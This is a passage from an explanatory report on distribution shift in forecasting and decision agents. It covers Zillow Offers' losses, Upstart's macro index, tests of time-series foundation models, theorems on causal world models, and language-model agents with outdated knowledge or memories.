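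The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon argue that the usual best forecast, the average outcome under today's distribution, is no longer the best if the distribution shifts before the outcome arrives. A regime-switching model can estimate how often breaks have happened but generally can't predict the date of the next one. Information from outside the data can sometimes supply the date, such as a government announcement that a payment holiday will end in June. Otherwise, an operator has to limit how much the agent can lose before there is evidence of the break.

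### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, had large losses of this kind. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. Zillow based its offers on a machine-learning model that estimates home values. To make a profit, it also had to forecast what each home would resell for, three to six months ahead according to GeekWire.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. Its inventory rose from 3,142 homes to 9,790, according to GeekWire. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million, or roughly $31,000 for each home it held, because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax.

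Zillow's losses continued after it recognised the problem. It had already paused new offers, but it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had under contract but had not yet bought.

Zillow blamed its forecasts. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. He told investors, "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). GeekWire says he attributed part of the volatility to the pandemic, which first froze the housing market and then sent prices up. Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing-data firm Zonda, also blamed the pandemic, saying in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models".

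That explanation fits real drift, because the same house had a different price outlook in September than in May. Zillow would not learn how wrong its May forecasts were until it sold the homes, and labour shortages delayed those sales by slowing renovations. As a result, Zillow had tripled its inventory before most of the evidence about its forecasts was available.

Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024), in *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, put more of the blame on management. Zillow was far behind its target of $20 billion in annual revenue, which required about 15,000 homes a quarter. Drawing on press reports, they describe Project Ketchup, an initiative that began in early 2021. Zillow stopped its pricing experts from changing the model's estimates and sometimes raised offers many thousands of dollars above the model's price. It called this "offer calibration", which is unrelated to statistical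 calibration. It also cut its fee to 1%, while its rival Opendoor charged 5%.

Gudigantala and Mehrotra point out that rivals faced the same housing market in 2021 without comparable losses, which suggests that an unpredictable market was not the whole explanation. The comparison is limited because it covers only one year and the rivals grew more slowly and had more experience.

Zillow calculated its published accuracy by comparing a home's sale price with its own estimate on the day of the sale. It reported a median error of 2.4% for homes on the market. Like a test on shuffled data, this figure gave no evidence about the accuracy of Zillow's forecasts of later prices, on which the business depended.

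Zillow's choice of homes was another weakness. Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, explained the problem in *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021). Owners know things that affect their home's value but are missing from an algorithm's data. Suppose two homes look identical in the data, but one is worth $280,000 and the other $320,000. If a buyer offers the average, $300,000, for each, only the owner of the worse home is likely to accept, and the buyer loses $20,000. A company can therefore overpay for the homes it buys even if its model is accurate on average across all homes. Seru said other buyers had mostly kept to standard homes, where these hidden differences are small, while Zillow also went after unusual ones and bid above its own model's estimates for standard ones.

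Zillow's public figures aren't detailed enough to separate these causes. Its write-down includes homes whose prices it forecast wrongly and homes on which it knowingly bid more than the model's price. Only the forecasting errors could be drift, which may explain why Zillow lost money on a typical home. But its managers chose how many homes to buy, and the growth in purchases clearly made the loss larger. If Zillow had bought 3,805 homes in the third quarter, as it did in the second, with the same write-down per home, the charge would have been about $120 million.

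### Upstart

Upstart reacts to economic change much faster. It runs a marketplace where banks and other investors fund loans, and it says it handles more than 90% of them without human intervention. Almost everything public about how its models work comes from the company itself.

Upstart publishes the monthly Upstart Macro Index, which estimates how far the economy has raised defaults on its loans above a long-run baseline. A value of 1.25 means 25% more defaults than the baseline. Upstart's model takes the calendar date as an input, alongside thousands of facts about borrowers and loans. To calculate the index, Upstart varies the date while holding the other inputs fixed, and treats the change in predicted risk as the effect of the economy. Upstart also models how borrowers move between stages of late payment, so it doesn't have to wait for full defaults.

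The index therefore estimates real drift. For the invented lender, it would rise to 1.5 under the real drift but stay at 1.0 under the covariate shift.

The pandemic and its aftermath gave Upstart a reason to build such a system. Government payments had helped US households keep up with their debts, so models trained on data from that period could overestimate borrowers' ability to repay once the payments ended. Upstart puts the index above 1.0 in every month since February 2022, with a peak of 1.68 in January 2024. If conditions had stayed at that peak, loans priced for an index of 1.0 would have produced up to 68% more defaults than investors had planned for. Upstart had 12 unprofitable quarters in a row before it reported a profit in August 2025, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Bad predictions could have caused these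 company-wide losses, but so could weaker demand or scarcer funding.

In the third quarter of 2025, the models erred in the other direction. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), executives explained that the index rose by almost 0.2 points and then fell back. In response, the models approved slightly fewer people, charged higher rates and offered some borrowers smaller loans. The conversion rate, the share of applications that end in a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. On about 2.1 million applications, that is roughly 69,000 fewer loans than at the old rate. American Banker reports that Upstart lent $2.9 billion in the quarter, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and that its shares opened 14.8% lower the next day.

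David Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, said its models were "maybe overreacting", but he preferred that to models that underreact. Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, said some of the movement in the models' estimates was sampling error, because Upstart has a lot of data but its borrowers are a small sample of the whole economy. He said new methods had reduced this error by about half, and he expected them to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion that come from recalibrating the model.

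The executives did not fully agree about the cause. Girouard told analysts that no other factor was involved. Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, said that competition had also contributed among borrowers with high credit scores, and that faster repayments had led the models to charge more. An analyst at Jefferies called the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Some investors have since sued, though no court has confirmed their claims. According to Berger Montague (2026), a plaintiffs' law firm, the complaint alleges that Upstart overstated how well the model performed and failed to disclose that the model had overreacted.

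Even after the fall, conversion was well above the 16.3% that Upstart (2025) reported for the same quarter of 2024, which makes the episode look less dramatic. In February 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) reviewed securities backed by Upstart loans and upgraded seven classes of notes, left 14 unchanged and downgraded one. This is reassuring but indirect evidence about the models, since the notes have a cushion that absorbs some losses before holders lose money.

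Upstart put the index at 1.49 on 3 December 2026, down from 1.53 a month earlier. It estimates that the economy is still causing about 50% more defaults than in normal times. Early readings have been imprecise. In May 2026, Upstart lowered its figure for March from 1.42 to 1.37, a larger change than the latest monthly fall. It stopped routinely revising published readings in July, so outsiders can no longer see how much later data would have changed them.

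### Reacting too slowly or too readily

By its own account, Zillow kept buying homes at prices its forecasts did not justify. Upstart turned away borrowers because of a signal that soon faded. An operator can reduce one of these risks by accepting more of the other, and the invented lender's numbers show why.

Suppose the lender calculates its own version of the index each month by dividing actual defaults by the 38 it expects. Even if nothing has changed, chance will typically move the number of defaults by about 6 in either direction, and the index by about 0.16. The index will rise by 0.2 or more in roughly one month in ten. Averaging four months of data halves this noise, but if default rates then jump by half, the averaged index will be only about 1.13 after the first month and will take four months to reach 1.5. Upstart has far more loans, so its overall index should be much less noisy,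 but its models also track changes within small groups, such as federal employees, where samples are smaller. Gu did not explain how the new methods reduce the error, so outsiders cannot tell whether they also make the models slower to respond to change.

Girouard's preference for overreaction makes sense if missed changes cost more than false alarms. Suppose the invented lender earns one unit on each loan that a borrower repays and loses ten on each default. In a normal month, group B's 276 repaid loans and 24 defaults produce a profit of 36 units. After the real drift, its 264 repaid loans and 36 defaults produce a loss of 96. The lender should stop lending to group B once it believes the chance of strained conditions is above about 27%. But frequent false alarms would undo the advantage. If the lender mistakenly stopped lending in three normal months for every strained month it avoided,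 it would give up 108 units of profit to avoid a loss of 96.

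## Whether general world models resist drift better

The invented lender's model is narrow because it contains only two default rates, learned from one company's loans at one level of interest rates. An operator who worries about drift might replace it with one of two main types of model trained on much more varied data. A world model learns to predict how an environment will develop, including in response to actions. It could estimate, for example, how many more borrowers would default if the lender charged them more. A time-series foundation model is a forecaster pretrained on many series, such as sales, temperatures and web traffic, that users can apply to new series without retraining. It normally extends a series into the future and doesn't estimate what a decision would change. Nearly all the experiments below test these forecasters, while the main theorems are about agents with world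 models.

People give three reasons to expect broad models to cope better with drift: broad training data covers more regimes, a model that takes recent history as an input can adapt without retraining, and a model that captures causes keeps working when correlations break. A model can have any one of these properties without the others, and each protects against different changes.

### Covering more regimes

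The lender's model failed because its training data contained no period of high interest rates. Broader training data, covering loans from many lenders, countries and decades, would include such periods. If the model also took the interest rate as an input, the rate rise would be a covariate shift into conditions its training data covered, and its predictions could stay correct without an update.

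The model needs information that distinguishes calm months from strained ones. Without the interest rate as an input, a model trained on the earlier half-and-half pool of calm and strained loans predicts 47.5 defaults per 1,000 loans every month. The actual number is 38 in calm months and 57 in strained months, so the model is off by 9.5 in both. The narrow model is exactly right in calm months but off by 19 in strained ones. In this example, training on both kinds of loans halves the largest error but makes predictions less accurate in calm months.

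An experiment on road traffic gives good evidence that the coverage of training data matters. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) trained Graph WaveNet, a neural network designed for traffic, on different parts of a year of vehicle counts and tested it on weekends. Its average error was 24.7 vehicles per 15 minutes when trained only on weekdays and 15.6 when trained only on weekends. To check whether the amount of data explained the difference, they also trained it on two samples of the same size. The error was 15.4 with the sample that included weekends and 29.3 with the weekday-only sample.

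This supports using data that covers the regime that arrives, which broad data may not do. On the same weekends, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two foundation models pretrained on many kinds of series, had errors of 26.1 and 23.8. A narrow model with the right days in its data had a far lower error than either.

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, reached a similar conclusion. The foundation models they tested did well on clean, repeating waves like those in their pretraining data, but poorly on two years of one household's daily electricity use. TimesFM, which has more than 500 million parameters, had an average error of 4.49 even after fine-tuning (further training on the household's own data). A network with about 49,500 parameters, trained from scratch on the same data, had an average error of 4.28. One household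 can't show that small models are usually more accurate, but it does show that a very large amount of data about other things can fail to replace a modest amount of relevant data.

### Adapting to recent history

The lender's narrow model receives only a borrower's group, so its input doesn't change when defaults rise. A forecaster that receives the last two years of monthly default rates can change its forecast even though its parameters stay frozen, because its input changes.

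Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, compare transformers, the neural networks behind most foundation models, with vector autoregressions, a standard tool in economics. A vector autoregression forecasts several series from their past values and gives each past value a fixed weight. A transformer recomputes the weights for every new stretch of history, so it can treat a rising series and a seasonal one differently without retraining.

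Most of these forecasters also normalize their input, and here the benefit is provable. Let x be the recent history, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation. The forecaster subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, passes the result through a network g, and reverses the two steps:

f(x) = s(x) × g((x − m(x)) ÷ s(x)) + m(x)

Now multiply every value in the history by a positive number a and add b. The new mean is a × m(x) + b and the new standard deviation is a × s(x), so the normalized history is the same as before. The network therefore gives the same output, and reversing the steps gives

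f(ax + b) = a × f(x) + b

If a change affects the history and the future in the same way, the forecast moves with it. Adding a constant to all the values leaves the error the same, and multiplying them by a constant leaves the error the same relative to their size. Suppose a forecaster predicts 3.8% after monthly default rates of 3.6%, 3.8% and 4.0%. If all rates rise by half, the history becomes 5.4%, 5.7% and 6.0%, and the forecast must be 5.7%. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this in the released software, where doubling a stretch of real traffic data exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts.

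The proof applies only if the whole history has changed. In the first strained month, the lender's history might be 3.8%, 3.8% and 5.7%. This is not a rescaled version of any calm history, so the proof doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover a change in the shape of the series, such as a seasonal peak that moves from January to April.

Bishi and colleagues examined nine shifts in three traffic datasets: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one set of road sensors to another. In seven of the nine, the error of the two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, stayed the same or fell. One exception was the weekend shift in the vehicle counts, which raised Chronos-2's error by 29% (interval from resampling days: 13% to 45%). TimesFM's error rose by 8%, but its interval includes zero.

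This harmful shift was the smallest of the three in its dataset by the usual measures of distance between distributions. Off-peak hours were much further from the reference data, yet both models' errors fell by about a third there. These distances mostly reflect changes in level, which normalization removes, and off-peak traffic is easier to forecast. Nine settings are too few to establish a general relation between distance and harm, but they show that a small measured shift can still be harmful.

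Nearly all of Chronos-2's loss came on Saturdays, when its error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. A likely reason is that it received only 128 hours of history, or just over five days. On a Saturday afternoon, that history includes few weekend hours apart from Saturday's own, but by Sunday it includes a full Saturday. Shortening the history to 48 or 24 hours left the error about the same or made it worse, but no test used a history longer than a week. If this explanation is right, adaptation begins only once the history includes enough data from the new regime.

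A lender also has to deal with the label delay. If outcomes arrive four months late, the forecaster's history contains only calm months until they arrive, and the lender has the same 76 unexpected defaults as with the narrow model. Adapting without retraining saves retraining time but doesn't shorten the label delay.

Bishi and colleagues also tried to repair the weekend failure by updating the model on each new stretch of history, which cut the loss on weekdays by 13% but raised it by 8% on weekends. Switching models by the calendar worked better. They used Chronos-2 on weekdays and a plain historical average, which had an error of 21.6, on weekends. An operator can do the same whenever the regime is known in advance, as with a payment holiday that has a published end date.

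### When recent history misleads

A forecaster that responds to recent history also responds to faults in it. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 21 models on energy, electricity-load and weather data. They gave each model the same history twice, once clean and once with an inserted fault, and compared the forecast errors. A robustness ratio of 1 means the fault made no difference.

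The three foundation models had the worst average ratios of all 21 models, at 555 for TimesFM, 512 for Chronos and 366 for Moirai. The next worst was 301. LSTM and GRU, two older types of neural network that process a series step by step, had ratios of 1.07 and 1.14. Zhao and colleagues describe the foundation models as the most accurate on clean data, but by squared error TimesFM ranked second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th.

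A few extreme cases inflate these averages. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai ranked 18th, 17th and 10th by typical loss. The type of fault mattered even more. Brief spikes and broken links between series raised no model's typical error by more than 18%. The extreme losses came from two other faults. In one, the history switched to a new trend and seasonal pattern while blocks of data went missing. In the other, a faulty sensor corrupted the readings that depended on it.

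In the first of these, Zhao and colleagues changed only the history, which then appeared to enter a new regime. The future that the models had to predict continued under the old regime, so a model that followed the apparent change was bound to be wrong. Even the rule of repeating the last value had a ratio of 106, because it also relies on the latest data. This is therefore not a test of concept drift, since after a real change, such as a lasting rise in defaults, following the change would be right. LSTM and GRU may have done well partly because they respond weakly to recent values, which would be a disadvantage under real drift.

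The benchmark is therefore better evidence about misleading records than about economic change. Lenders do face misleading records, such as low default counts during a payment holiday. A forecaster that relied on those counts would predict few defaults after the holiday, when the postponed ones arrive.

Foundation models can also mispredict how long a real change will last. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six artificial patterns, changing one property of a series at a time and keeping the random noise the same. Both models tended to overestimate persistence, the extent to which a high or low value carries over into the next one. Both also failed abruptly on a series whose trend reversed at fixed intervals. A lender's forecaster with the same bias would overpredict how long a brief jump in defaults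 would last. The test series were artificial, though, and real defaults may be persistent enough for the bias to matter little.

### Learning causes

The earlier example of a central bank that changes its rule shows why learning causes might help. A model that had learned the effect of interest rates, not just their correlation with inflation, would have stayed accurate as long as it knew the new interest rate.

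Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) gave this intuition a formal basis in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is how much worse it does than the best possible policy. They proved that an agent that keeps its regret low under a large enough set of shifts must have learned more than correlations, because its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's regret is zero.

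The lender's numbers show the idea behind the proof. With the earlier payoffs, a gain of one unit per repaid loan and a loss of ten per default, lending pays as long as the chance of default is below 1 in 11. An observer tells the agent how likely strained conditions are, varies that probability, and finds that the agent stops lending to group B at the 27% threshold given earlier, or exactly 3 in 11. The observer already knows that group B's default rate in calm conditions is 8%. At the switching point, the two conditions must average out to the break-even rate:

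(8/11) × 8% + (3/11) × strained rate = 1/11

The strained rate must be 12%, so the observer has worked out what the agent assumes about conditions it has not yet encountered. Richens and Everitt apply the same reasoning to every variable that affects the payoff.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent learns exactly which shift has occurred before it decides. A lender normally has to work this out from late and noisy data.
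- The shifts include interventions on every variable that matters, far more than any economy would produce in a few decades.
- The decision doesn't influence the other variables that determine the payoff. This fails for a lender that sets interest rates, because a higher rate can itself push a borrower into default.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing.

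In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) removed the need for distribution shifts. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of steps, and that succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would. One can then work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The longer the sequences the agent can handle, the more accurate these estimates must be. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a model of these probabilities.

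The theorem's most important assumption for drift is that the environment is stationary, meaning that the probabilities being recovered never change. It also assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. An agent could fully meet these conditions in a low-interest economy and have an excellent world model of only that economy. The theorem therefore gives us reason to expect capable agents to contain world models, but no reason to expect those models to survive a change of regime.

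Neither theorem shows that broad training produces robustness. The 2024 theorem shows that a robust agent must have learned causes. Whether any particular model has learned them is an empirical question, and the evidence is not encouraging.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) tested the practical version of the claim on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they trained some models on all the available inputs and others only on inputs that plausibly cause the outcome, then tested both kinds on a different group or place. The models with all the inputs were more accurate in the new setting in every task. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between the original setting and the new one.

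Lending suggests why. A missed payment on another card may be only a symptom of financial trouble, but it will probably still predict defaults after interest rates rise, so a model that excludes it loses useful information. The causal model would do better only if something broke that link, such as a rule that kept missed payments off credit records. Nastl and Hardt mostly compared different groups of people and institutions rather than successive economic regimes, so their tests may have included few changes of that kind. Their experiments covered only the shifts that happened to be in the data, whereas the theorem covers a huge range of shifts, including extreme ones.

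Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether accurate prediction shows that a model has learned the underlying structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict well, and then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have predicted the forces easily, but this model's predictions implied a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems. They conclude that such models can rely on shortcuts that work for one task but not for another.

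If accurate forecasts in a simulation don't prove that a model has learned gravity, a good record in one economic regime is weak evidence that it has learned why people default on loans. Even a lasting statistical link between two economic series doesn't settle whether one causes the other. As Chen and Wang point out, past interest rates may improve a forecast of inflation without showing what would happen if the central bank chose a different rate. Economists usually need extra assumptions to predict that effect, and a model pretrained only to continue series has no stated assumptions to check.

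### Results on economic series

The traffic, energy and orbit studies can show how broad models succeed or fail, but not how often they would on economic data. Two of the forecasting studies include economic series.

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. They first forecast the next 12 points of 7,200 artificial series, generated from nine known processes with histories of 24 to 200 points. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in all 36 combinations of process and length. Every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best method in at least one combination. The strongest classical method was automatic ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors.

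In one of the nine processes, which is close to a structural break, the level of the series jumps by ten times the usual noise about 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods here, and its advantage grew with the size of the jump. Each method's prediction ranges were meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time. The classical methods' ranges contained it 97% to nearly 100% of the time, because the jump had made the series look extremely variable. TimesFM-3's ranges contained it 83% to 89% of the time and were about half as wide. An agent whose limits depend on such ranges could therefore avoid becoming far too cautious once a break is in the history.

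Breadth alone doesn't explain this robustness. Ebrahim and colleagues ran four other foundation models on the same series, and their worst errors were 2.18 to 3.06 times the best, much like ARIMA's 2.22. ARIMA's worst case fell to 1.62 when they left out seasonal series with only two full cycles of history. The advantage disappeared at longer horizons. On a growth curve that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by the 48th step, and two other foundation models also predicted a decline.

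Ebrahim and colleagues tested forecasting methods on 101 monthly series from FRED-MD, a database of US macroeconomic statistics. Each method received the 240 months up to December 2024 and forecast the next 18. They measured errors relative to those of a simple rule on past data, so lower scores are better. ARIMA scored 0.540, a foundation model called TiRex 0.556 and TimesFM-3 0.607. These differences were not statistically significant. In a few series, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement much too far, which raised its average error. One such movement was the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, where a mistake like this would matter to a lender.

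In the other study, *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) examined how much data classical methods need to catch up with foundation models. They compared foundation models with four classical methods on 30 public datasets, training the classical methods on 2% to 100% of the available data. Foundation models stayed ahead at every training size on 16 datasets, while at least one classical method caught up at some point on the other 14.

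The economic series were among those where simple methods caught up with the foundation model soonest. On an average of FRED-MD series, a classical method was ahead with just 21 months of training data. On exchange rates, repeating past values was ahead with 91 days of data and stayed ahead with all the data. Jerome and Simon observe that most of the series where this happened early were smooth and persistent, which makes simple extrapolation hard to beat. They noticed this pattern afterwards, and when they tried to predict the result from properties of the data, they did no better than always guessing that the foundation model would win.

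These experiments vary the amount of data, not the amount of drift, but they are relevant after a regime change, when an operator may have only a short history from the new regime. Ebrahim and colleagues found something similar on 1,000 mixed monthly series. With the last 24 months of history, the best foundation model had an error of 1.03 and the best classical method had 1.10. With 48 months, the two groups performed equally well. So breadth seems to help most while data from the new regime is scarce.

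Fine-tuning on a short history does not reliably increase that advantage. Jerome and Simon fine-tuned by training a small number of added parameters. This improved the best result by more than 5% on three datasets and worsened it by more than 5% on 11. On one short weekly series, the error rose by 52%.

None of these results concerns the probability that an individual borrower will default. Tabular foundation models are closer to that task, but those that Loza and colleagues tested also lost accuracy under shift. Agents built on language models may also rely on facts learned in training that are now out of date.

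### When the test data was in the training data

A forecaster can score well on an old period because it has learned to forecast, or because its pretraining data contained the answers. Suppose a forecaster averages 10% error on series it hasn't seen, but has memorized a fifth of the test series and predicts those perfectly. Its measured error will be 8%, so it will look better than a rival that averages 9% without having memorized any, although it will do worse on new series.

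Overlap between pretraining and test data is hard to avoid because developers pretrain on the same public data that researchers use for testing. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an analysis by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series foundation models. About 94% of the datasets had appeared in at least one model's pretraining data. Meyer and colleagues also found that an overlap of 0.1% could change a model's average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

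The studies above address possible overlap between test and pretraining data in different ways. Artificial series can't have been in the pretraining data, though developers often include similar ones. Bishi and colleagues compared weekdays and weekends within the same dataset, so any memorized data could have helped with both. The FRED-MD test used months after the documented end of TimesFM-3's pretraining data. TiRex and Chronos-2 were released during those months, so Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the comparison from November 2025 onwards. ARIMA still came first, at 0.722, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.857, ahead of only the naive rules.

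Testing a foundation model on private data doesn't fully prevent leakage from its pretraining data. The invented lender's loan records have never been public, so no foundation model can have memorized them. But TimesFM-3's pretraining data includes Google search activity up to the end of 2022 and Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, which could reflect the pandemic and the interest-rate rises of 2022. If the lender tests the model on its own loans from 2022, the model may already have learned from those series how that year developed. The test then wouldn't show how well the model will perform in the next regime, which is what the lender needs to know.

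### Choosing a model and testing it

Broad training helps most when a change resembles something in the training data, or only moves or stretches a series. The table applies this to changes a lender might face. Its entries combine the results above with reasoning about lending, and no study has tested them on loans.

| Change | Does breadth help? | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| All default rates rise in proportion | Yes, for a normalizing forecaster | Only after the new level fills the history it receives |
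| An earlier regime returns | Yes, if the training data covered it | The inputs must show which regime it is |
| A new product has little history | Often | A simple method may catch up within months |
| Seasonal peaks move or trends reverse | Not reliably | Foundation models failed on similar changes in traffic and artificial data |
| A new policy changes how borrowers respond | Only if the model has learned the right causes | No forecasting test here shows that one has |
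| Records become misleading | No, and it may do harm | The model may follow false changes |

A lender with years of its own data that mostly fears new rules or faulty records should keep the narrow model and focus on monitoring. A lender entering a new market, or expecting the return of conditions that other lenders have already faced, has better reason to try a broad model. Licences can also limit the choice. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's released parameters, so a commercial lender would need separate terms or a different model.

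Before choosing, the lender can replay past regimes:

1. Pick several past changes, such as a recession, a sharp rise in interest rates and the end of a payment holiday. For each one, train the narrow model only on data from before the change. Nobody can remove a period from a foundation model's pretraining, so use a version that its developers released before the change, or a change that came after its data ends.
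2. Release outcomes to each model only when the lender would really have had them. With a four-month label delay, a forecast made in June can use the outcomes of loans made up to February.
3. Include cheap rivals, such as last year's default rate, a historical average and ARIMA. Include the current model as well, with whatever recalibration and retraining the lender would normally carry out.
4. Score each regime separately, and the first months after the change separately again. Compare average predicted risk with the actual default rate in each, since a good average over ten years can hide a disastrous six months.
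5. Add artificial changes to recent data that the models can't have met. Multiply all default rates by 1.5, move the seasonal peak, and insert three false months with almost no defaults. A good forecaster should follow the first two changes and recover quickly from the third.

Whether a broad forecaster appears to handle drift better can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the invented lender's real drift lasts a year. If no one updates the narrow model, the lender has 228 more defaults than the model predicts. A broad forecaster that adapts fully as soon as outcomes arrive, after four months, would reduce this excess to 76. Multiplying the narrow model's two probabilities by 1.5 at the same point would also reduce it to 76, without requiring a new model or the renewed safety evidence that a new model needs.

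## Language-model agents with outdated knowledge

Many newer agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text. Software around the model sends it a prompt containing the task and relevant information, then carries out the action specified in the model's reply.

Suppose the invented lender uses such an agent to decide which applications to approve. For each application, the agent looks up current interest rates, retrieves notes on similar past cases and makes a decision. Four parts of the agent can go out of date, each at different times.

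| Part | How a fault could show (invented examples) | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from training | Without a search, the agent gives the old, low interest rate as the current one | Switch search off, ask about dated events and find where accuracy drops |
| Stored memories | The agent keeps following a note, saved in calm conditions, that group B is profitable | Compare the outcomes in memory with recent outcomes of the same decision |
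| Tools and data feeds | A rate feed stops updating, or a credit bureau changes its scale, but every request still returns a plausible number | Check timestamps, request values with known answers and compare a second source |
| Underlying model | The vendor replaces the model, and identical applications get different decisions | Run a fixed set of applications several times on each version |

A lender that checked only the final decisions might see that something had gone wrong, but not which part to fix.

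### Knowledge after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest text in its training data. Language models perform worse on text written further past that date. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al.) described this problem as early as 2021 and found that larger models did not solve it.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23.3%). With its own web search, it answered 93.5% correctly, excluding questions it declined to answer.

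Search helps less when the answer is hard to find. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) wrote questions about recent news that usually require several searches. Models scored 3.5% to 21.5% without search, and search raised their scores by 17.0 to 74.5 percentage points. *OKBench* (2025) reports that even a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored above 90% on simpler questions about the day's news when given three retrieved articles. Scores without search also depend on how easy the answers are to guess. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 67% on questions about 2024 news in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025).

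An agent with search can still give an outdated answer. In one test by Walters and colleagues, a prompt dated August 2026 asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had become chief executive five months earlier. Luna answered from search snippets without opening a page in 53.6% of its searches.

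Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Because the models chose when to open a page, this comparison alone doesn't show that reading prevents errors. In a more convincing, direct test, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt, possibly because, in measurements inside the model, the page raised the new club's score but did not lower the old club's score enough.

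The hypothetical lender should therefore put the current interest rate into every prompt rather than rely on the agent to search for it. It should also test the agent with both outdated and true claims, since an agent that agrees with everything would pass a test with only true claims.

A vendor's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to when the gaps in a model's knowledge begin. OpenAI gave December 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4 Turbo, but *NeoQA* (2025) found that the model's accuracy on weekly news quizzes fell sharply from about March 2023. This is probably because training data contains less text about the last months before the cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates a model's effective cutoff by asking 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from a five-year period and finding the points at which accuracy changes abruptly.

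### Memories that were once true

Many agents save records of past actions and results outside the model, then retrieve them in similar cases. A record can be true when the agent saves it and false when the agent uses it. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, propose to treat each record as a hypothesis and check it against the environment's current responses:

1. After each action, GLOVE finds earlier records of the same action in the same situation, and calculates how often the new outcome occurs in them.
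2. If that share is below a chosen threshold, the outcome counts as a surprise. A set number of surprises in a row for the same situation and action triggers a check.
3. GLOVE repeats the action several times and records what happens.
4. It deletes the old records for that situation and action and stores the new ones.

Where repeating an action would be unsafe or impossible, GLOVE hides the contradicted records and waits for similar cases to come up naturally.

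Yin and Du tested this on simulated tasks that they changed partway through. In a simulated web shop, a GPT-4o agent with a basic memory succeeded in 85% of 20 rounds before any change and in none after each of two successive changes. With GLOVE, it succeeded in 85% after the first change and 95% after the second. On a grid where the agent must avoid holes, GLOVE raised its success rate from 0% to 75% and 80%. GLOVE made little difference on a driving task where the old memories still worked.

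An agent can perform worse with outdated memory than with no memory. When Yin and Du changed the shop's hidden scoring rules, an agent without memory scored 87.5, while agents with four kinds of memory scored between 75 and 81.2. GLOVE raised three of those four agents' scores to between 93.8 and 98.8 but left the fourth at 75.

Overwriting old records with the latest results did not work as well as GLOVE. In the grid task, moving down became dangerous after one change and safe again after a second. An agent that kept only its latest result for each move never moved down in the 381 actions after the second change, so it never recorded that the move was safe again. With the same total number of interactions, GLOVE achieved 31 successes and the best of six simpler updating rules achieved 18. A lender faces the same problem if its agent stops lending to group B, because it then receives no new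 outcomes from that group to correct the agent's memory when conditions improve.

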